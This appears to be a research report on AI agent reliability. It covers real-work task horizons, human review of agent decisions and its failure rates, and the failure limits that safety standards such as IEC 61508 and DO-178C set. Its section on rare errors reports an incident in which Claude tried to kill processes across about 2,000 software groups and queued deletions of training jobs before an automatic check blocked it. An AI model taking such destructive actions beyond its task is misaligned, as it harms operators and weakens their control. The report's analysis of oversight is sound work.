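AI companies have begun to add to the benchmark evidence on long tasks by publishing how often agents succeed at work their own staff assign. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports success rates for agents used in the company's research organisation. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, left out cases with uncertain outcomes and grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would need. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But in the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention.

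In November, OpenAI published a second report with the same main title. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the report's estimates of how often agents completed tasks without human intervention.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The type of task mattered at least as much as its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models.

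These figures allow a rough test of the constant-hazard model on real work. Tasks in the second group are about twice as long as those in the first, so under the model their success rate should be the square of the first group's. That gives 5% in March and 21% in October, but the actual rates were 13% and 35%. Success fell more slowly with length than the model implies, which would happen if some tasks suit agents much better than others. Researchers may also have assigned long tasks only when they expected an agent to handle them.

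Naam (2026), an author and investor, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data of this kind contradict the benchmark trends. Naam compared horizons at an 80% success rate. Faisal reports horizons for real work of about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam's benchmark-based estimates for the same models are 41 and 33 times as long, or roughly six hours for Google and nine for OpenAI.

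There is a large gap between AI models' benchmark scores and their performance on real work. According to Faisal, OpenAI acknowledged in November that its models do worse on the tasks its employees assign than on those in METR's original set. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Two of the six have the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

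The ratios of 33 and 41 are much less certain because Naam inferred these models' horizons from their scores on Epoch's index, rather than using METR's measurements. The conversion adds its own error to the uncertainty in METR's figures.

The two sides also measure human time differently. METR times skilled people who are new to the project, and it acknowledges that professionals who know the work would often be faster. A job that takes an insider one hour and a newcomer three would count as a three-hour task on METR's scale. METR's tasks are also self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Its researchers found that agents performed substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests were used.

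Some assigned tasks may have been impossible, as Naam's critics objected. This could explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it. A logistic curve through OpenAI's two October figures, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths in the two groups, has an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, in line with Naam's adjusted figure. If a fifth of the tasks in both groups had been impossible, the 80% horizon for the rest would be about 44 minutes, which is still only about a twelfth of the benchmark estimate.

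Using an 80% success rate also enlarges the gap. At 50%, the same curve gives a horizon of about 2.2 hours. METR's highest 50% horizon for a public model is 27 hours, about 12 times as long, compared with 33 times at 80%. The 80% figure is also less well supported. Agents succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks in both groups, so the curve has to be extrapolated far below two hours to reach 80%, and the example of Opus 4.6 shows how unreliable such extrapolation can be.

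Naam also argues, from OpenAI's data for June to October at 80% success, that real-world horizons are growing much more slowly than the benchmark trends predict. On the curves through OpenAI's figures, the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 to 16 minutes between March and October. But the 50% horizon rose from about 51 minutes to 2.2 hours. It doubled roughly every five months, not much slower than METR's 3.6 months. Neither rate is precise, because there were only two groups of tasks. If the pattern is real, agents at OpenAI became able to finish much longer tasks some of the time, but staff could give them only slightly longer tasks with reasonable confidence.

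There is less evidence from Google. Naam took its figures from the company's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon, an October 2026 model. The model's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Google, 2026), finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It adds that agents are automating some parts of the work but people remain involved. This is compatible with a short 80% horizon but does not confirm the nine-minute figure, because slow experiments or scarce computing power could also keep research from speeding up.

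## Handing uncertain cases to people

An agent that fails on many cases can still be useful if a person handles the ones it would get wrong. In selective operation, the agent completes a case alone only when its confidence passes a threshold, and otherwise refers it to a person. The benefit depends on whether the agent is less confident when it is wrong, and on whether the person notices the error.

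### Coverage and errors among accepted cases

The cases that the agent handles alone are called accepted cases, and coverage is their share of all cases. Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage. It also lowers the error rate among accepted cases if the agent tends to be more confident when it is right.

Suppose two refund agents each handle 1,000 cases and make 100 errors. The first reports 97.5% confidence in 800 cases and gets 20 of them wrong, then reports 60% confidence in the other 200 and gets 80 wrong. The second reports 90% confidence in every case. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first agent's confidence helps distinguish its successes from its failures.

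With a threshold of 95%, the discerning agent has a coverage of 80%, and its error rate among accepted cases is 2.5% instead of 10%. The uniform agent refers everything. If the company lowers the threshold to 85%, the uniform agent refers nothing and all 100 errors go through. If it referred 200 cases at random, those would contain only about 20 of the errors, and the error rate among the other 800 would still be 10%.

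*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much human work better discrimination saves. Sixteen agents audited patient records, answering questions such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The researchers chose each agent's threshold on 375 cases and tested it on another 375. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but Sonnet had better discrimination, at 0.68 compared with 0.60. To support a claim of at least 76% overall success, GPT-5.4 had to refer 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 29.6%.

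Some real agents resemble the uniform one. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave just five distinct confidence values and could meet the target only by referring every case. Accuracy and discrimination were almost unrelated across the 16 agents, so a company cannot assume that a more accurate agent is better at choosing which cases to refer.

No agent in the study got more than 83.7% right, even on the half of cases where it was most confident. The discerning refund agent has a discrimination of 0.83, whereas the real agents scored between 0.56 and 0.71. Chatrath and colleagues used no human reviewers and instead assumed that people would resolve 90% of the referred cases correctly.

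*REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a much better result. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, the agent made 251 decisions (69% of the total) alone, and 250 of them were valid, even though its confidence scores were off by about 13 percentage points on average. With one error in 251 decisions, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.9%, at 95% confidence. Raising the threshold to 0.95 reduced the share of decisions the agent made alone to 44%.

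### Choosing the threshold

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the best threshold from the cost of a review and the cost of an error. If the agent has a probability p of being right, acting alone has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of an error. The agent should therefore refer a case when

p < 1 − (cost of review / cost of error)

If a review costs $5 and a wrong refund costs $100, an agent should refer any case in which it is less than 95% confident. Over 1,000 cases, the discerning agent would cost $3,000, with $1,000 for reviews and $2,000 for errors. The uniform agent would refer every case, which would cost $5,000.

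This rule assumes the reviewer is always right. If reviewers miss half the errors, each review prevents only half the expected loss, and the best threshold falls to 90%. Poor review is a reason to refer fewer cases, or to stop using the agent for that work.

The rule is hard to apply when errors are very costly. If an error costs $1 million and a review still costs $5, the confidence threshold is 99.9995%. Checking that an agent's confidence is accurate at that level would take hundreds of thousands of cases.

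Agents that decide for themselves when to refer a case use very different thresholds. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions such as whether to approve a loan, and told them how accurate the prediction was likely to be. They estimated the accuracy at which each model would refer half of its cases, which was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano. By the same estimate, Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B would refer more than half of their cases even if their predictions were always right.

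Instructions helped some models more than others. When the researchers told Qwen3.5-9B that an error was four times as bad as a referral, it chose correctly between acting and referring in 64% of cases, up from only 62%. That rose to 79% when the model could also reason at length. Training on worked examples raised it to 100%, but only when the prompt stated how accurate the prediction was. Without that figure, the model made up its own and chose correctly in about 84% of cases. Where possible, a company should therefore apply the threshold in the scaffold and not leave the choice to the model.

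### How much a reviewer can remove

If a person reviews every case, the remaining error rate is the agent's error rate multiplied by the share of its errors that get past the reviewer.

| Share of errors that reviewers miss | Error rate if people review all 1,000 cases | Error rate if people review only the discerning agent's 200 referrals |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
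| 50% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| 86% | 8.6% | 8.9% |

With selective operation, the error rate cannot fall below 2%, because nobody reviews the accepted cases, which contain 20 errors. But reviewing 200 cases carefully can leave fewer errors than reviewing all 1,000 carelessly. If reviewers miss 5% of the errors in the 200, the overall error rate is 2.4%, compared with 5% if they miss half of the errors in all 1,000.

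Reviewers can also reject correct work. If e is the agent's error rate, m the share of errors that reviewers miss, and f the share of correct results that they wrongly change, the error rate after reviewing every case is

e × m + (1 − e) × f

If an agent gets 10% of cases wrong, and reviewers miss 20% of its errors and turn 2% of its correct results into errors, the final error rate is 3.8%. The reviewers introduced nearly half of those remaining errors themselves.

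### Experiments with clinicians

People often accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it, which is called automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

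Training people to use AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. The advice was correct in all six cases for one group and contained deliberate errors in three cases for the other. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted the AI.

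After adjustment, diagnostic scores were 14 percentage points lower in the group with flawed advice. If correct advice helped both groups equally, scores were about 28 points lower in the three cases where the advice was flawed. The trial had no group without AI, so it measured how much wrong advice lowered scores relative to correct advice, but not whether these physicians would have done better alone.

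Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, compared the accuracy of 46 physicians in dermatology with and without AI. The physicians made 736 decisions on multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer with its cited sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

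The cited sources made physicians more willing to accept both good and bad advice. When the AI was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 decisions if they thought no source supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. The difference is large, though it comes from only 48 decisions.

The published counts can also be analyzed as if the AI were the agent and the physician its reviewer. The AI was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. When it was wrong, the physicians' final answer was right in only 31 of 92 decisions, so they failed to correct 66% of its errors. They also gave a wrong final answer in 67 decisions where the AI was right. Although the AI helped the physicians, their review raised the error rate from 12.5% for the AI alone to 17.4%.

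That result may not carry over to clinical practice. The questions came from public benchmarks, which models may have seen in training. On open-ended questions about newly published cases, the best result for Llama 4, the model family used with the physicians, was 62%, which would leave more errors for a reviewer to find. Review could also be worthwhile if the errors physicians caught were more dangerous than those they introduced, which the study did not measure.

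Two pathology experiments gave contrasting results. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts changed their judgement to match the AI in 67 of 560 assessments. They corrected an error in 29 of these and abandoned a correct judgement in 38. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which accuracy fell after AI assistance in 0.6% of observations and rose in a larger share. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations. Pathologists adopted a wrong prediction to the patient's detriment in 12 observations, which is 0.2% of the total but 10% of those where the AI was wrong.

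A warning about the specific case can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 72 physicians, all of whom received AI advice that contained errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the AI's average benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three models from different families. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because the ratings came from outside the model that gave the advice, the method may also suit agents whose own confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right.

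### Approval habits of people who use coding agents

Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported 97%. Many users also write rules that approve some commands in advance, so the agent doesn't ask. In June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written such a rule, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

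Users who approve nearly every request may still be careful, because most requests are harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. With manual approval, 720 of these would have interrupted the user, and an automatic reviewer refused only seven of the 720. If those decisions were right, a careful person would also have approved about 99% of the 720.

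Anthropic tested users' attention more directly by hiring 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. During each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing manual approval with its own product. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake could not damage their own projects, so they might have been more careful at work. Still, the miss rate of 86% was high enough that even much more attentive users could let most dangerous commands through. If one in every 1,000 commands an agent proposes is dangerous, users with an 86% miss rate would approve about 86 dangerous commands for every 100,000 proposed.

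### Rare errors, late takeovers and loss of skill

In the Codex sample, a user would have read about 100 harmless requests for each one that deserved a refusal. People find it hard to stay alert under such conditions. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those after 50 or more requests. The physician trials had deliberate errors in three of six cases, a far higher rate than reviewers of a good agent would face, so they may understate how many errors people miss in routine work.

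Improving the agent therefore improves the combined system by a smaller factor. Suppose an agent's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, but reviewers now miss 60% of errors instead of 20% because they rarely see one. The error rate after review falls from 2% to 0.6%, so a tenfold improvement in the agent yields only about a threefold improvement overall.

If an agent has to ask before it acts, the case can usually wait until someone has time to review it. If it acts while a person watches, that person must notice the problem, understand it and stop the agent before it does damage. Anthropic describes an internal incident in which Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 groups of running software and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. An automatic check stopped it, but a person who was only watching might not have had time to.

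Long runs make it harder to take over because the person has more to catch up on. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before it stopped, but the longest 0.1% of runs exceeded 45 minutes by January 2026. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and very experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which Anthropic takes as a sign of active monitoring. But people commonly interrupted to supply missing technical information or because the agent was slow, and the data do not show how many harmful actions they failed to stop.

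A refund request can wait in a queue until a person is free, but a physical system may allow only seconds for someone to take over. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers about 140 metres in the five seconds a driver might take to regain control, so it needs a way to stop safely if nobody takes over in time. The person may also perform worse in a hurry. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure led to larger errors when experts abandoned correct judgements, although it did not make them do so more often.

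Handing only uncertain cases to people may also weaken the skills they need to review them. If the agent handles all routine cases, reviewers get less practice, and new staff may never learn what ordinary cases look like. In the mammogram experiment, experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions much better than inexperienced ones, which suggests that practice matters. But the experiment compared different people and did not measure whether using AI reduced anyone's skill.

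### Where human review works well

Human review is most useful when checking a result takes much less effort than producing it. A clerk can confirm in seconds that an airline cancelled a flight, even if the agent needed several tool calls to prepare the refund. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify.

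Being able to undo actions also helps, because reviewers can correct errors they missed at first. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If the same were true of a company's agent, people would need to check only 80 of every 10,000 actions before they took effect, and could give each one much more attention.

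People are more likely to object when a request gives them a real decision to make. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections probably reflect users' preferences rather than errors in the plans, but the higher rate suggests that users read plans more closely. However, reviewing a plan cannot prevent mistakes the agent makes while carrying it out.

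There is also good evidence that people often do better with AI than without it. NEJM Journal Watch describes a randomized trial in which 92 physicians worked through five complex cases. Those with access to GPT-4 made significantly better decisions about patient care. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted the AI before or after forming their own opinion.

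Neither that trial nor the GPT-4 trial showed that physicians with AI did better than the AI alone. A hospital can find out whether AI helps its physicians by comparing them with and without it, but a company that relies on people to make an agent safer needs to compare the agent with and without human review. The evidence that review helps agents is much weaker than the evidence that AI helps physicians.

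### When review counts as a safety measure

A company should not claim that review gives more protection than it has measured. It can plant errors in normal work, as Anthropic did, and count how many of them reviewers catch. If reviewers catch all of 60 planted errors, the company can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than about 5% of errors of that kind. The planted errors must be rare enough to keep the work realistic, so if they appear in one of every 100 cases, the test would take 6,000 cases.

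Planted errors should also resemble the agent's real ones. People and AI often find the same cases difficult, so reviewers may catch obvious planted errors but miss the ones the agent makes. In the dermatology study, the AI was wrong in 92 decisions. Physicians had initially been wrong in 44 of those too, and they did not reach the right answer in any of the 44.

Chatrath and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold on one set of cases and testing it unchanged on another. They also calculate how accurate reviewers must be for the claim about the whole system to hold. To support the 76% target, reviewers had to resolve at least 67.7% of referred cases correctly with Claude Sonnet 5 and 89% with GPT-5.6 Luna. If the company has measured its reviewers' success rate, it should use the lower end of the confidence interval in this calculation, not the average.

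Reviewers must work under the same conditions in the test as in actual use. They need direct access to the underlying records, because an agent's summary or choice of sources can make a wrong answer look well supported. They also need enough time and expertise to reach their own judgement, authority to refuse, and a chance to do so before any irreversible step. A legal duty to have a person approve each action does not guarantee any of this. If the company changes the model, the threshold or the number of cases per reviewer, it needs to measure the miss rate again.

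## The failure rates that safety-critical industries require

Measuring how many errors reviewers miss gives the error rate of an agent and its reviewers together, but it does not show whether that rate is low enough. To determine what is low enough, engineers in safety-critical industries first decide how often a particular harm may happen. They then estimate how much of that harm other safeguards prevent, and use this to calculate how often the component in question may fail.

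### From a harm to a limit

IEC 61508 is a general standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, from railway signals to radiotherapy machines. A short guide by its publisher, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2004), illustrates the first steps with a machine that has a rotating blade under a hinged cover. Engineers first do a hazard analysis to find out what the safety function must do. In this example, it must stop the blade within one second when someone lifts the cover by 5 mm. They then do a risk assessment to find out how dependable the function must be, based on whether a failure would bruise a cleaner's hand or amputate it, and whether people lift the cover many times a day or less than once a month.

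Suppose a chemical tank could burst and kill a worker, and the company decides to tolerate this at most once in 100,000 years. The ordinary control system lets the pressure rise too far about once every five years. A relief valve should then open, but fails to do so once in every 100 times, so the tank would burst about once in 500 years. To reach its target, the company adds an automatic shutdown that may fail at most once in every 200 times it is needed.

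Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, a support page from a maker of industrial controls, gives the general formula:

permitted probability of failure on demand = h / d

Here h is the tolerable rate of the harm and d is how often the function is needed. For the shutdown, h is 0.00001 per year and d is 0.002 per year, so h/d is 0.005.

The calculation is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. If residue from the tank clogs both the relief valve and the shutdown's pressure sensor, both safeguards can fail at once. In IEC 61511, the process-industry version of the standard, IEC (2003) tells designers to look for such shared causes.

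### The four safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs), and SIL 4 is the strictest. Each level has two ranges of permitted failure rates. For a function needed about once a year or less, such as the tank's shutdown, the standard limits the probability that it fails when needed. For a function needed more often or all the time, it limits the number of dangerous failures per hour. IEC (1997) set these ranges in the first edition, and the 2010 edition kept them.

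| Level | Used on demand: probability of failure when needed | Frequent or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The tank's shutdown, with a limit of 0.005, needs SIL 2.

A function used on demand meets SIL 4 if its probability of dangerous failure is below 10⁻⁴. Summaries often get this wrong. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, give the requirement as below 10⁻⁵. That is the lowest probability the IEC lets anyone claim for a single system, because it considered this the limit of what relatively complex systems could achieve.

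Designers who need more protection can combine independent systems, such as one at SIL 2 and one at SIL 1 in place of one at SIL 3. For process plants, the IEC advises against relying on a single SIL 4 function where this can reasonably be avoided, because that level of performance is hard to achieve and maintain.

The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) analyzes a typical system that closes two valves when the pressure in a pipeline or vessel gets too high. It has three pressure sensors and duplicated computer hardware. The first calculation gives one failure in 777 demands. Allowing more for failures that affect several sensors at once, and for annual tests that miss some hidden faults, raises this to one in 295. The system stays within SIL 2, but by a much smaller margin. The valves account for about 80% of the final failure probability and the computer for less than 0.1%, though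 the computer's share includes only random hardware faults, not mistakes in its program.

### Aircraft, cars, reactors and medical devices

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) classifies aircraft system failures by their effect. The FAA's current guidance for large aircraft, *AC 25.1309-1B*, gives these limits.

| Class | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour, at most about |
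|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

The limit of one in a billion comes from the certification of Concorde. British regulators in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed about a tenth of them to failures in the aircraft's systems. They concluded that all system failures together should cause less than one severe accident per ten million hours. Because checking this total was impractical, they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the limit equally among them, which gives one per billion hours for each. *AMJ 25.1309*, an older European version of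 the guidance, acknowledges that the number 100 is arbitrary.

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years will fly 90 million hours. A type of failure that occurs at the maximum allowed rate would have about a 9% chance of happening at least once in that time.

Besides limiting the failure rate, the FAA requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, except in rare cases where it agrees that the failure is not foreseeable. It counts several failures as one if the manufacturer cannot show that they are independent. An agent whose mistake alone could bring down an aircraft would therefore be unacceptable even if its developer could prove a failure rate of one in a billion.

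Carmakers use a related standard, ISO 26262, which sets four automotive safety integrity levels, from ASIL A to ASIL D. Engineers rate each hazard on the severity of the possible injuries, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how easily the driver or others could avoid harm. ASIL D applies only to hazards with the worst rating on all three. Its target for random hardware failures is less than one per 100 million hours, and the target for ASIL B and C is less than one per ten million. A hazard gets the second-best rating for avoidability if at least 99% of drivers could normally prevent the harm. If an agent drives and nobody is ready to take over, engineers can no longer count on a driver to prevent harm, so the same hazard may need a higher level.

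Nuclear standards categorize a plant's functions by their importance to safety, with functions such as emergency reactor shutdown in the highest category. They also rely on backup systems of different design. International nuclear standards suggest that no one should claim a failure rate below about one in 10,000 demands for a single software-based system, however carefully it is built.

Medical device makers set their own criteria for acceptable risk under ISO 14971. The companion standard for software, IEC 62304, sorts software into three classes, depending on whether a failure could cause no injury, minor injury, or serious injury or death. When manufacturers assign a class, they must assume that the software will fail, and they may count only safeguards outside the software as reducing the risk.

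### Why software has no failure rate of its own

Engineers can calculate from past use how often physical parts such as valves and sensors wear out or break. Software failures come from design errors rather than wear, and Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C* explains that the aerospace industry has no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for such errors.

Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, give the example of a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fail on 29 February 2020. They also cite the opposing view of Ladkin and Littlewood, who accept that software fails every time the same circumstances recur, but argue that probabilities still apply because nobody knows when those circumstances will arise. That argument is sound if the operational profile is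 known, but the four years of failure-free operation in the example did not include a 29 February.

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, therefore specifies how developers must work. They write requirements, trace each one to the code, test the code against them and document the results. The standard requires more work when a software failure would have more severe consequences. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools for such software, lists 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and someone other than the developer must check 33 of them. It lists 62 objectives for software whose failure would have major consequences, and only eight of those need an independent check.

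Tables of these levels often list 10⁻⁹ next to the top one. That figure is the limit for the failure of the aircraft's function, and DO-178C states that meeting the level does not give the software that failure rate. IEC 61508 is less strict and, as Daniels and Tudor note, recommends statistical testing of software as one form of evidence. But it also states that engineers can calculate whether hardware meets the targets, and must otherwise rely on judgement and careful development.

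This approach works badly for language models. Developers can write requirements for the scaffold and the tools, and trace them to the code. But nobody writes a model's billions of weights by hand, and developers can't trace a particular weight back to a requirement. A good development process can therefore support claims about the software around the model, but it is much weaker evidence about the model's decisions. To assess those decisions, developers rely far more on observing how often the agent goes wrong.

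### From failures per hour to errors per decision

Suppose an agent makes 100 decisions an hour, and one in 1,000 is critical, meaning that it could be dangerous if wrong. The agent then makes a critical decision once every ten hours on average. This is far more often than once a year, so the hourly limits apply. If λ is the permitted number of dangerous failures per hour, n the number of decisions per hour and q the share that are critical, the permitted error rate on critical decisions is

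e = λ / (n × q)

In this example, n × q is 0.1, so the permitted error rate is ten times the hourly limit.

| Level | Permitted error rate on critical decisions | Average time between dangerous failures at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 11 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 114 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 1,140 years |
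| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 11,400 years |

Using the on-demand column of the SIL table for an agent in frequent use would be a serious mistake. That column appears to allow an agent at SIL 1 to get almost one critical decision in ten wrong. This would mean a dangerous failure about every 100 hours, which is 1,000 times as often as SIL 1 permits for a function in frequent use.

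Measured error rates are far above these limits. The REFLEX agent had the best result of the agents discussed earlier, with one invalid decision in the 251 it made alone. An agent with that error rate on critical decisions would have a dangerous failure about every 15 weeks of continuous operation, 40 times as often as the SIL 1 limit allows. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in five of 78 airline runs, and at that rate a dangerous failure would happen about every six and a half days. Claude Opus 5 failed 33.5% of its runs on Microsoft's office tasks, which would mean a dangerous failure every 30 hours.

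But these figures are not rates of dangerous failure, and the last two are per run, not per decision. If a run had ten decisions and any error made the run fail, a 33.5% failure rate would mean an error rate of about 4% per decision.

Many failures are also harmless. An agent that controls a machine can stop it when nothing is wrong, which interrupts production, or let it run when someone is in the way. IEC 61508 limits only the second kind of error. If only one in 100 of the agent's wrong critical decisions were dangerous, it could get up to one in 100 critical decisions wrong and still meet the SIL 1 limit. An agent with the REFLEX error rate would then meet that numerical limit. Whether an agent meets the limit can therefore depend on the share of its errors that are dangerous, which ordinary benchmarks do not measure.

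Benchmarks also count a refusal and a harmful action equally as failures. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* points out that software doing the wrong thing is often more dangerous than software that stops working. An agent that gives up and alerts someone may be safer than one that completes more tasks but occasionally opens the wrong valve.

Benchmark scores can also make an agent look safer than it is, because some tests don't detect skipped safety steps, such as the airline agent's missing identity check. Critical situations tend to be unusual, so an agent may make more errors in them than in routine ones. Any extra errors would barely change its average error rate, because 999 in 1,000 decisions are routine.

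If a process plant's control system does not follow the safety standards, engineers may not assume that it causes a dangerous failure less often than once in 100,000 hours. They also may not credit it with reducing a risk tenfold or more. IEC wrote these limits for conventional controllers, but an agent that controls a plant would fall into the same category, so the plant would need other safeguards for most of its protection.

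### As good as the person it replaces

Under a rival standard, an agent is safe enough if it causes no more harm than the person who does the work now. Applying this standard requires human error rates, which vary greatly by task. METR cites research in which people failed trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts.

Engineers often use HEART, a method that J. C. Williams published in 1986, to estimate human error in industrial work. Its starting values come from research on human performance.

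| Type of task | Typical error rate |
|---|---|
| Familiar, well-designed and highly practised, in ideal conditions | 0.04% |
| Routine and quick, needing little skill | 2% |
| Fairly simple, but done in a hurry or with little attention | 9% |
| Complex, needing a high level of understanding and skill | 16% |

Analysts then multiply these values to allow for poor conditions, for instance by up to 11 if there is too little time to notice and correct an error. Difficult professional judgements can have even higher error rates. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, the physicians on their own answered 29.2% of the dermatology questions wrongly.

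A person would not meet SIL 1 in the example above either. A person's error rate on critical decisions would be four times the limit even at HEART's 0.04%, and 50 to 100 times the limit at METR's figures for trivial tasks. Industries therefore don't usually leave such decisions to one person without alarms, interlocks or a second check.

On software tasks, agents may already match people by one measure. METR recorded how often its human testers succeeded, so success rate can be plotted against task length for both people and models. On these curves, GPT-5 was more reliable than people on tasks of up to about 4.5 hours, and Claude Opus 4.5 was more reliable at practically any length. But the testers had weak incentives to finish, and their fitted success rate on the longest tasks was only about 22%. If better-motivated people had succeeded about twice as often on those tasks, Opus 4.5 would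 have been ahead only on tasks of up to 36 minutes. Most failures on these tasks are also unfinished or incorrect software, so the comparison is little evidence of whether people or agents would cause more harm.

The main argument for a human benchmark is that keeping an agent out of use can also cause harm. Suppose people make a fatal error in one of every 10,000 cases and an agent would do so in one of every 20,000. If a regulator bans the agent until it reaches one in a million, five more people die in every 100,000 cases than if the agent were used, unless the ban leads developers to produce a better agent sooner. Comparing with existing performance also has precedents, such as aviation's limit of one in a billion, which started from the accident record of the time rather than an abstract idea of acceptable risk.

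One objection is that people work within systems designed around their mistakes. Pilots check each other, and nurses query strange prescriptions. An agent that replaces one of them may make no more errors than the person did but catch fewer of other people's. The FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify crew errors, so aviation has no official human error rate for an agent to match. Safety analysts instead assume that pilots will respond correctly to a warning if they can recognize it and have time to respond.

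People's errors also tend to be more varied. If 1,000 pharmacists each have a one-in-1,000 chance of misreading a new label, about one of them will misread it. But if 1,000 pharmacies use the same agent and it misreads the label, all of them may get it wrong on the same day. The agent could therefore cause a far larger accident even if its average error rate over many labels is the same as the pharmacists'. It may also handle far more cases than a person, so the same error rate per case could mean more harm overall.

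How an agent compares with a person also depends on which person is chosen. An agent that outperforms a tired trainee may be worse than an experienced specialist, and the trainee and the specialist may handle different cases. A fair comparison would use the people who would otherwise do the work, in their normal conditions and with their usual support.

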